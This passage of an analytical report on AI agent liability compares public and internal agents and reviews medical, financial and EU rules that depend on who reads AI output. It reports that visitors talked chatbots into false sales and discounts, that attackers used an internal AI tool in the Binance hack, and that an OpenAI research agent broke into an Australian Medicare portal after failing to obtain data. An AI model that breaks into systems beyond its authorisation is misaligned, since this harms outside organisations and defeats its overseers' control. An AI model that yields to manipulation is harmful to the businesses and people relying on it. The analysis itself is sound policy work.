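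If the clerk sends the passenger a rule the agent invented, the passenger is an injured outsider, just as she would be if the agent had given it to her on the website. She may even have an easier claim. In English law, an employer can be vicariously liable for a careless employee who uses an AI tool, but nobody can be vicariously liable for the tool itself, because it is not a person. The airline is responsible for the error either way, so a clerk's review saves it money only by reducing the number of errors that reach passengers.

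Employees can also have claims. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work remains with the employer even if it delegates the task. The taskforce considers that an employer who owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes, even if the decision to use the system was not negligent. The stewardess whose roster leaves her too little rest could rely on this if fatigue led to an injury.

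Some internal tools also harm outsiders who never see the output. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's software, which employers used to screen applications, discriminated against them. In July 2024 a US federal judge allowed the case to proceed against Workday as an agent of those employers. The ruling shows that a supplier may have to answer to people who have no contract with it, although the judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

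### Who should pay

Schneier and Sanders argue that a company should answer for an AI agent as it would for a person doing the same job. If it were liable for a human writer's mistakes but not for a machine's, it would have a financial reason to replace the writer with a less reliable machine. They accept that this would make some uses of AI unprofitable, because they think the law need not accommodate a system that people cannot trust.

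To show the scale of the problem, they calculate that Google's AI Overviews produce 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure is lower. The count is also a poor measure of harm because, as they acknowledge, most of the errors are benign.

The airline is also best placed to stop the agent from inventing a refund rule. It wrote the real rule, it can restrict the agent to the published text, and it can correct the error for everyone once it learns of the problem. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to test for risks before release.

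That incentive depends on how many people claim. In the worked example, wrong answers about baggage fees and refunds cost passengers €78,300 a month. If passengers recover only a tenth of that in compensation, the airline pays €7,830. A safeguard that cost €20,000 a month and prevented the whole loss would save passengers far more than it cost, but the airline would lose money on it. Regulators' fines and a cheap way to claim can each close part of the gap between what passengers lose and what the airline pays.

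Others would make developers pay more of the cost. Noema published an argument that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, because under ordinary American law the injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours product liability because it focuses on defects in the product, which are easier to examine than a developer's internal practices. Plaintiffs are already testing that approach in American courts, in suits over chatbots and self-harm.

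The argument is persuasive for faults that a deployer cannot find or fix, such as a model that fails to use the documents it was given, but less so when the airline supplied an outdated fare table. The UK taskforce makes a similar distinction. It expects developers of narrow applications to owe a duty of care more often than developers of general-purpose models, who will usually not be liable for downstream uses they could not foresee.

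The Oxford trial and the economics of credence goods suggest that users often can't easily check an agent's answers, which weakens the case for making them bear the loss. That case is stronger when the user knew the answer was false, or when she chose and instructed the agent herself. A person who sends her own agent to buy a ticket is more like a deployer than a customer. But she did not build the agent, and Schneier and Sanders ask why anyone would trust a purchasing agent whose provider refused to take responsibility for its mistakes.

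A court can make the airline pay the passenger even if the airline and the developer have not settled their dispute. The airline can then recover the money from the developer if their contract includes an indemnity, a promise to cover such losses. A large airline can probably negotiate one, but a small travel agency that accepts the developer's standard terms may have to pay the whole cost of an error it could not have prevented.

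## Who can reach the agent, and what the agent can reach

The passenger who received the invented refund rule had asked an ordinary question, and the agent made the mistake on its own. Premise 5 instead concerns harm that depends on who is using the agent. Anyone can open the airline's website, including someone who wants a free flight and someone who is thinking about suicide. People who consider internal agents more dangerous reply that a stranger can do little with an agent that only answers questions, while an internal one may be able to empty an account or shut down the booking system.

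The two sides are talking about different things. *Access* is who can get text to the agent. *Authority* is what data the agent can read and what actions it can take without someone approving each one. The airline's website agent has wide access, because anyone can write to it, but its authority is usually narrow, such as reading the published fare rules. An agent that helps engineers maintain the booking system has narrow access but may be able to change every booking.

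Access depends on whose text the agent reads as well as on who can log in. If an internal agent summarises email for the complaints department, anyone who writes to the airline can reach it. An agent's authority includes everything the software allows it to do, even if the airline intended less. If the website agent's connection to the booking system can open any booking, and only written instructions limit it to the current passenger's, its authority covers every passenger. A visitor who gets it to ignore those instructions can read other people's travel plans.

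### Talking an agent into things

A language model receives the deployer's instructions and the customer's message in the same form, as text. Developers train models to put the deployer's instructions first, but models do not always do so. A determined visitor can also keep trying. A clerk who has refused the same caller four times grows suspicious or hangs up, but an agent often has no memory of earlier conversations.

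In December 2023 a chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website agreed to sell a visitor a new Tahoe SUV for $1. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, the visitor had manipulated the chatbot into agreeing with any statement, and it called the sale "a legally binding offer". The chief executive of Fullpath, which supplied the software, said in remarks that Gizmodo relayed that people had spent hours on such attempts, and that the chatbot had resisted many of them and never disclosed confidential data. He had a product to defend, but his account shows that the chatbot could resist many attempts and still embarrass the dealer with one reply.

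Gizmodo pointed out that the dealer could undo everything the chatbot had done, because the chatbot had only written a sentence about a sale and had not handed over a car. The parcel company DPD had a similar experience in January 2024, when its chatbot insulted the company, according to Fortune (2024). Embarrassment harms a company, but the company can recover from it fairly easily.

In a more recent case, the customer went as far as placing an order. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to offer discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to invent one and then raise it to 80%, and the chatbot then produced a coupon code. He ordered goods worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled the order. The story comes from a social media post, so the details are uncertain. If it is accurate, the business had to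 deal with an angry customer and possibly a legal claim over the discount.

In July 2024, Fortune reported on shoppers haggling with a chatbot that a retailer had set up to negotiate prices. Those who could not fool it compared discounts to see who had got the best one. One of them guessed that the seller had set the price limits in separate software and used the language model only for conversation. That would be a sensible design, because customers could argue with the chatbot for as long as they liked without getting a price below the seller's minimum.

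An agent with authority to make offers can cost its owner money even when nobody manipulates it. tarantas.news' *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations* describes a Toronto dealer whose AI assistant, "Quinn", offered a customer $27,162.79 for his used BMW X3, about $7,000 more than the dealer was willing to pay. In a showroom, a salesman would have seen the figure before the customer did. The customer had filled in an online inquiry and did not know he was texting with a chatbot. The dealer tried to withdraw the offer, and lawyers became involved.

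In all these cases the company stood to lose money or reputation. When a visitor talks an agent into revealing someone else's data, the victim is someone outside the conversation. A man trying to find his former wife could ask the airline's agent which flight she has booked. She would not know he had asked, so she could not object or complain. The airline might not notice either, because the agent looks up bookings all day.

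### People in distress, and minors

Most visitors aren't trying to manipulate the agent, but some are so distressed that an ordinary answer can hurt them. Employees can be distressed too, but a colleague or manager might notice, while on a website nobody has that role.

An early example is Tessa, a chatbot deliberately offered to a vulnerable audience. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was promoting Tessa while closing its long-running helpline. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot, and it gave her advice on losing weight. The association took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that the chatbot would replace the helpline's staff, according to Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*.

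Tessa's weight-loss advice was dangerous because of who was reading it. The same advice would be unremarkable on a fitness website, so a test that checked only whether each statement was true might have found nothing wrong. A helpline worker reviewing it as a draft would have deleted it at once. The association was relying on the reputation of an earlier version of Tessa, which researchers had designed to help prevent eating disorders. Michigan Public (2023) reported that AI features added later had led to the weight-loss advice.

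Tessa's narrow authority did not prevent harm, because its words alone could cause it. This leaves a serious gap in the argument that public agents are safe as long as they cannot do much. The argument works when someone tricks an agent into promising a car, since the dealer can refuse to deliver it, but it fails when a sick person has already followed harmful advice, because nobody can cancel the advice at that point.

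The largest legal test of how a company treats such users began on 14 October 2026, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts under consumer protection law. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona adds that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests for safety.

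OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It conceded that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and built-in model protections for younger users. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

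No court has ruled on the allegations, which may all concern events before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Florida had already sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to children.

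The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested whether the new teenage version made a difference. Its staff posed as teenagers and ran a set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. This is a fairly good design because it compares the product with itself, though real teenagers may write differently from the testers. The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates, and says it has full editorial independence.

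The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some results were worse than before the launch. ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the conversations called for. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects, a history that a teenager who opens an account during a crisis would not have.

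The institute also tested OpenAI's age screening, which tries to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT so that minors get the protected version even if they don't register as minors. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to that version during repeated tests over many days, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. An airline that only asks users to tick a box confirming they are adults has less information than OpenAI, so it should assume that children are using the chat.

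People in distress also contact services that weren't designed to help them. Few people confide in an airline, while some use ChatGPT as a general-purpose companion. Yet Jake Moffatt wrote to Air Canada's chatbot on the day of a grandmother's death. The airline's agent should be able to recognise someone in danger without treating every grieving passenger as an emergency, since most of them just want to know the fare. A clerk tells the difference by listening to the caller and asking another question.

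### The case that internal agents are more dangerous

Internal agents often need wide authority to be useful. An agent that drafts the airline's quarterly report needs the sales figures before investors see them, and one that repairs faults in the booking system needs permission to change it. The easiest way to grant this authority is to let the agent act with the permissions of the employee it works for. An employee who has been at the airline for ten years may be able to open hundreds of folders that she never looks at. An agent acting in her name can search all of them in minutes, and its requests look like hers to the airline's other systems.

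An engineer also sees less of the agent's work than a clerk who reads a draft reply before sending it. She may ask the agent to fix a fault and see only the result, after it has run dozens of commands on a live system. No one reads those commands before they run, so one of them could delete the wrong records. On this view, the whole argument for treating public agents differently relies on employees checking the work of internal ones, and that check is missing where a mistake would do the most harm.

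Narrow access also doesn't guarantee that only trustworthy people will use the agent. A thief who takes over an employee's computer can give her agent instructions, and the agent has no reason to doubt them.

The attack started in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that the second engineer downloaded a test assignment containing malicious software onto his work computer near the end of the second interview.

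On 20 October the attackers used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it they compromised the computers of two employees who worked on the wallets. One of these computers held a token for installing software on Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers used the token to run a malicious script. Binance's wallets then sent them 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, followed by other currencies.

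The AI tool was only one part of the Binance hack. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but the theft itself relied on stolen credentials and an overly powerful token. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that every step apart from the use of the AI tool was conventional and needed no model. The attackers might have found another way from the second engineer's computer to the wallets. Still, Binance considered the tool important enough to rebuild both it and the controls on who could use it.

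The size of the loss supports the opposing view better than the role of AI does. An airline would have to pay out 21 million wrong refunds of $300 each to lose as much. Investigators and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, and Binance promised to cover all its customers' losses, a promise few companies could make. None of the safeguards that protect customers from a chatbot's mistakes would have helped, because a warning label, a link to the policy or a complaints form does not stop a thief with an employee's password.

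The fake interview also reveals a weakness in how employees report problems. Segal notes that an engineer who suspects he downloaded something malicious during a job interview can't report it without admitting to his employer that he was looking for another job. Segal has no information on whether this happened at Binance. The worked example assumed that clerks would report half of the errors they catch, but employees may report a much smaller share when reporting would embarrass them.

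### Harm to people who never used the agent

Binance's customers had accounts with the company, but in June 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI harmed an organisation that had no dealings with OpenAI. Researchers there had asked the agent to study spending on medicine. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

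Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent got the portal's server to carry out instructions without using an account or a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small file to test what it could do. OpenAI told the Australian government it had found no evidence that the agent opened patients' records or deleted anything.

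The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, and emailed the agency in charge of the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox.

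The damage seems to have been small, since the portal held non-sensitive information. The delay in noticing the intrusion matters more for the argument about safeguards. Under Premise 3, errors last longer when outsiders receive them, because outsiders don't recognise them. Here the outsider, a government agency with its own security staff, did not notice the intrusion. The agent's owner, which had the logs, took weeks to notice it. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that other organisations should assume they cannot see what their internal agents are doing either, unless they monitor the agents' actions in real time.

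According to Information Age, the agent also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models typically have. It is understandable for a developer to remove them for research, because its own staff are not trying to misuse the model. But those safeguards can also protect people outside the company who are affected by the agent's actions. An agent with an internet connection can reach any organisation that is online, even if only a few employees can give it instructions.

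In July, in an incident similar to the Medicare breach, an experimental OpenAI model entered several computer networks without permission, including those of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) blames a "complete lack of oversight" and has subpoenaed OpenAI for information. This is an investigator's accusation, but OpenAI does not dispute that the intrusion happened. The company told the Associated Press that it had found no comparable incident in its review of misaligned models.

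An internal tool can also harm outsiders with text alone. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia gave a government department a report on the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000.

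The consultants, like the clerk, read the output first, had the expertise to check it and could have looked up each reference in a minute or two. They still missed the error, and so did the department. Rudge, an outsider who knew the subject, found it when he read the report. This counts against premise 1, because the best checker was a member of the public. But Rudge was a specialist, and the people on welfare whose penalties the report covered would have had much more trouble spotting a false citation.

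Limits on the tool's authority would not have prevented this, because the tool needed only permission to write. The Medicare agent, by contrast, did damage by taking actions that no employee had reviewed first. An organisation that wants to protect outsiders from its internal agents therefore has to watch what the agents do on other people's systems and make sure staff really check the text they send out.

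### Many small losses or one large one

These incidents show that the opposing view is right about the size of the worst losses, but not that an organisation can relax when it opens an agent to the public. The argument in premises compares the same agent when different people use it. Moving an agent from the call centre to the website lets more people reach it without reducing its authority. An engineer's agent that controls the booking system is a different agent, and the dangers it poses do not make the one on the website any safer.

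A rough formula shows how access and authority combine:

expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success

Access to an agent mainly determines how many attempts there are to misuse it, and the agent's authority limits the loss from each success. Suppose the airline's website agent has 100,000 conversations a month and can make goodwill payments of up to €300. In 500 of these conversations, someone tries to get a payment they don't deserve, and 2% of them, or 10, get the full €300. The airline loses €3,000 a month. Suppose also that a hijack of the engineers' agent would cost €1.8 million and happens on average once in 50 years, or 600 months. The expected loss is again €3,000 a month.

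These numbers are invented, and chosen to give both agents the same average. An airline that looked only at that average would spend the same amount on both and might buy the same protection. But it can count the undeserved payments, change the agent that makes them, and see within a month whether the losses fall. The engineers' agent could run for ten years without an incident whether the true rate was one in 50 years or one in 20, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. The airline has to examine what that agent could do and limit it in advance.

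The formula leaves out people in distress, who aren't trying to misuse the agent and whose losses are not only financial. It also treats attempts as independent, but a method that works once on a public agent can spread to thousands of people the same day.

| Agent | Access | Authority | Main danger | What most needs protecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff search tool for fare rules | Narrow | Narrow | An employee passes on a wrong answer | The employee's time and sources for checking |
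| Website agent that answers questions | Wide | Narrow | Wrong advice, manipulation, harm to people in distress | The person reading the answer |
| Engineers' agent in the booking system | Narrow | Wide | A hijack, or a mistaken command | The data and systems it can reach |
| Website agent that opens bookings and pays refunds | Wide | Wide | All of the above | The reader, other passengers and the airline's systems |

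The agent in the last row is the most worrying, because wide access multiplies the risk from wide authority. Suppose the airline connects its website agent to everything the engineers' agent can reach, and ten people a month still persuade it to do something it shouldn't. If only one in 100 of them does €1.8 million of damage, that happens about once in ten months. The expected loss from this alone is €180,000 a month, compared with €6,000 for the two separate agents together.

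Airlines have good reasons to build something closer to that last agent, because a passenger whose flight is cancelled at midnight would rather be rebooked than told how to request a new booking. But each added power changes what a stranger can gain by manipulating the agent and what a confused passenger can lose by misunderstanding it. A year of good behaviour while the agent could only answer questions doesn't show what will happen once a persuasive visitor can get it to make payments.

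## How sector rules change with the audience

Under American law, a program that suggests which type of over-the-counter allergy drug would suit a patient can be exempt from classification as a medical device if it is designed for doctors. The exemption is unavailable if the program is designed for patients, even though they can buy any of these drugs without consulting anyone. Finance, consumer protection and government also have rules that depend on who receives a message, and these rules show how much lawmakers value having an expert check it.

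### The American exemption for advice to doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on that exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, dates it to 29 January, about three weeks after the version it replaced. The guidance does not bind anyone, but it explains how the FDA reads the statute. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

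1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, a diagnosis or practice guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

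The first two criteria concern the software's inputs, and the other two concern who reads its output. A tool for patients fails criterion 3 however accurate it is. The guidance explicitly states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

The FDA gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic to a clinician, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A single recommendation would normally fail criterion 3, because it directs the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A developer whose phone app gave the same recommendation to patients could not rely on this enforcement policy.

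Classifying software as a device does not ban it. The FDA has separate policies under which it chooses not to regulate some low-risk software, and it intends to apply them to tools for patients too. The intended audience therefore helps determine whether the agency has authority over a product, and the risk affects how much of that authority it uses.

The FDA recommends that developers meet criterion 4 by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. This is like giving the airline's clerk the fare rules. The FDA also warns against giving the clinician too much detail.

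The clinician also needs time to review the basis for the software's advice. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail criterion 4 even if a specialist reads it, because she probably can't complete that review before she has to act. The agency also cites automation bias, which it says increases when there is no time to consider other information. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt from device rules, but one that predicts trouble within 24 hours cannot.

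However, the exemption depends on what the software is meant to let doctors do, and developers do not have to show that doctors catch its mistakes. The dermatologists described earlier could read an AI assistant's sources and still sometimes replaced a correct answer with its wrong one. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their software meets criterion 4. A test that included wrong recommendations would be more informative than one that only asked doctors whether the explanation was clear.

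### A scale in place of a line

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency stresses on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA began its work on earlier AI devices with a discussion paper in 2019 and issued the key guidance years later. Any binding rules for generative AI devices may also be a long way off.

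The paper proposes rating each software function on two scales. The first is how independently it acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, or a diabetic how to adjust her insulin, ranks high. The software only produces words in all three cases.

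For generative AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA treats who reads the output as a factor that could raise the risk, rather than as a separate dimension of it. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's paper identifies patient-facing functions as potentially riskier because patients may lack the knowledge to recognise an incorrect output.

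Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists. The existing exemption only separates health professionals from everyone else. Considering generalists separately would treat the ability to check a tool's output as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better. In the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists caught far fewer wrong suggestions than very experienced ones, yet the exemption would put both groups in the same class.

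The paper also points out that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction could make a chatbot seem safer but does not make the instruction less directive. A chatbot could also seem safe at first because it gives only general information, then end up telling the patient what to do, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations and not only first replies. It would also count needless trips to hospital as a harm, so that a developer could not pass every test with a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department.

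The FDA is considering a testing approach modelled loosely on how clinicians qualify. Developers would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using methods that range from replaying past cases to a prospective study, which not every device would need. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the software runs during real care but nobody acts on its output.

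In the Oxford trial, a chatbot's exam scores did not predict how well people did with it, which is a reason to be careful with the cheaper evaluation options when the reader is a patient. Shadow deployment has a similar limitation, because it can't show whether patients would misunderstand advice they never see. Conversations with trained actors, which the FDA also lists, are closer to real use, but an actor who has learned the case may mention a sudden headache that a real patient might leave out.

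The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this because a study done before release covers only one version of the software. That is a fair point for products whose underlying model may change without notice. But monitoring that relied on complaints would miss bad advice that patients never recognise. The paper's other suggestion is to have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, which does not depend on patients noticing a problem.

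### How industry and doctors responded

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects to presuming that a tool is riskier simply because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It argues that the FDA should look at the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output.

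This objection is better than it first appears, because it would have the regulator look for the check itself instead of inferring it from the reader's job title. But the later appointment may never happen. Many people in the KFF poll mentioned earlier consulted a chatbot before deciding whether to see a provider. If a chatbot reassures a patient and she stays home, the doctor who was supposed to review its answer never sees it. A developer relying on that review should have to show that it usually happens.

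The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also worries that a small change in wording could abruptly change which rules apply to a product, which could lead companies to design around the boundary. The existing exemption already has this problem. A company can avoid device rules by labeling its tool "for health professionals only," even if patients can easily open it. Because the guidance depends on the intended user, it matters a great deal whether that label is credible.

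Medical groups were more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. A doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline but cannot test the model that produced it.

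Mental health chatbots are the hardest case, because the patient is often alone with them. In a paper for an advisory committee meeting on these chatbots, the FDA notes that some operate without a health professional's oversight. The American Medical Association has asked Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions and to have the FDA review any that do. According to Healthcare Dive, the association argued that existing rules were not written with tools in mind that can move from casual conversation to therapeutic guidance within one interaction.

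### Clinics, therapists and companions under state law

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

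So a patient gets either a reviewer or a warning. This gives clinics a reason to have someone read their messages, and it avoids warnings that might lead patients to ignore advice a doctor has approved. But the exemption does not depend on how carefully the doctor reads. If she approves forty drafts in ten minutes, her patients lose the warning and gain very little from her review. The evidence that experts often defer to AI makes this a serious weakness. The law also covers only health care organisations, so it does not help a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about her headache at home.

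Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on AI in therapy. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Companies cannot offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

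Illinois allows AI-written text to reach a therapy client in a plan that the therapist has approved, but not directly from a chatbot, even if the same model would write the same sentence in both cases. Utah took a milder approach in 2025, allowing mental health chatbots but requiring them to disclose that they are not human. This keeps help available to people who cannot get a therapist, but it relies on a notice that a distressed person may disregard.

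States have also begun to regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Both laws exclude customer service bots and various business tools, so an airline's agent would normally be exempt.

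### Retail investors and institutions

American brokers have long worked under rules that depend on the audience. FINRA, which oversees them, sorts their written communications by audience under Rule 2210. The rule excludes a firm's internal communications from the institutional category.

| Communication | Who receives it | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Only banks, insurers, large investors and similar bodies | Procedures for review, or training and follow-up checks instead |
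| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | Supervision, but usually no approval of each message |
| Retail | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A qualified principal normally approves it first |

The rule is based on the assumption that a bank can judge an investment brochure for itself but a retiree can't. The firm must therefore have a *principal*, a senior person who has qualified to supervise others, read the brochure on the retiree's behalf. Firms must also adapt the detail and explanations in any communication to its audience.

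FINRA treats all investors as retail unless they qualify as institutional. A person or company generally needs at least $50 million in assets to qualify by size, so the self-employed plumber from the first section would normally count as a retail investor. Wealth is only a rough sign of expertise, because someone who inherits $50 million can qualify without knowing anything about bonds.

FINRA applies the same rules to chatbots. It has told firms that an AI-generated message can fall into any of the three categories, depending on its nature and who receives it, and that the firm remains responsible for the content. But a rule written for brochures, which a principal can approve once for thousands of customers, fits awkwardly when a chatbot writes a different reply to each customer.

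If each reply is correspondence, nobody needs to approve it beforehand. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells 100 customers in a month, in slightly different words each time, that a fund charges no exit fee. Each reply looks like a private letter, but together they give false information to far more than 25 retail investors and can do as much harm as a bad brochure. A firm that wants to respect the purpose of the rule could have a principal approve the facts the chatbot draws on, such as the fee table, and then review samples of its replies.

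In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies mainly on existing rules and said in 2025 that it did not plan to write new ones for AI. Its Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Where appropriate, firms must test whether customers understand their communications before sending them. A bank whose chatbot explains mortgages therefore has reason to check what customers believe after talking to it, as the Oxford trial did for patients. The duty does not protect the bank's own mortgage advisers.

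### What Europeans must be told

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that supply AI systems for direct contact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A passenger chatting with "Emma from customer care" therefore needs to be told that Emma is an AI, while an employee who opens a tool called "AI drafting assistant" needs no further notice.

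The Act has an exception much like California's for text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI generated the text unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Requiring editorial responsibility is useful because it gives readers an identifiable person or company to blame if the reviewer was careless.

The Act treats decisions about people differently. An organisation that uses one of the Act's listed high-risk systems to make or help make such decisions must inform the people concerned. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for benefits. The claimant must be told even if an official reads the system's output and makes the final decision, and in some cases she can also demand an explanation of the system's role. In California, by contrast, patients lose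 the notice when an expert reviews a message. The European rule is safer if officials tend to approve whatever the system recommends.

These duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026. Under the amended timetable, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, so a claimant does not yet have these rights under the Act. However, the EU's data protection law already restricts important decisions that are fully automated, and where it permits them, it often gives the person a right to human review.

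The Act relies on notices for outsiders, who cannot be trained, and on training for employees. Since February 2025 it has required organisations to see that staff who use AI systems know enough about them, although the European Commission later proposed softening this duty. Suppliers of high-risk systems must also make it possible for the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of automation bias.

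### A chatbot for New York's business owners

The UK competition authority's guidance holds businesses responsible for their AI agents. It also advises them to disclose their use of AI, check regularly that the agent is working properly and fix problems quickly. New York City's experience shows why disclosure should be only one of these measures.

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, which investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling them to break the law. For example, the chatbot said that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, errors a city lawyer would have caught.

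The business owner who read the advice was not the only person at risk. If an employer followed it, a waiter who had never seen the chatbot would lose part of his tips, and the employer would still have broken the law. The chatbot displayed a warning that its answers could be wrong, and the city strengthened that warning after the report. The warning might satisfy a law that required only a notice, but it would not help the waiter.

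The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online while the city tried to improve it. In January 2026, almost two years after the first reports of its errors, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down. He announced the decision while discussing the city's budget, calling the chatbot unusable and citing its cost.

### Four ways to replace the expert reader

Four devices recur in these rules, and each depends on an assumption about how people behave.

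| Device | Examples | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
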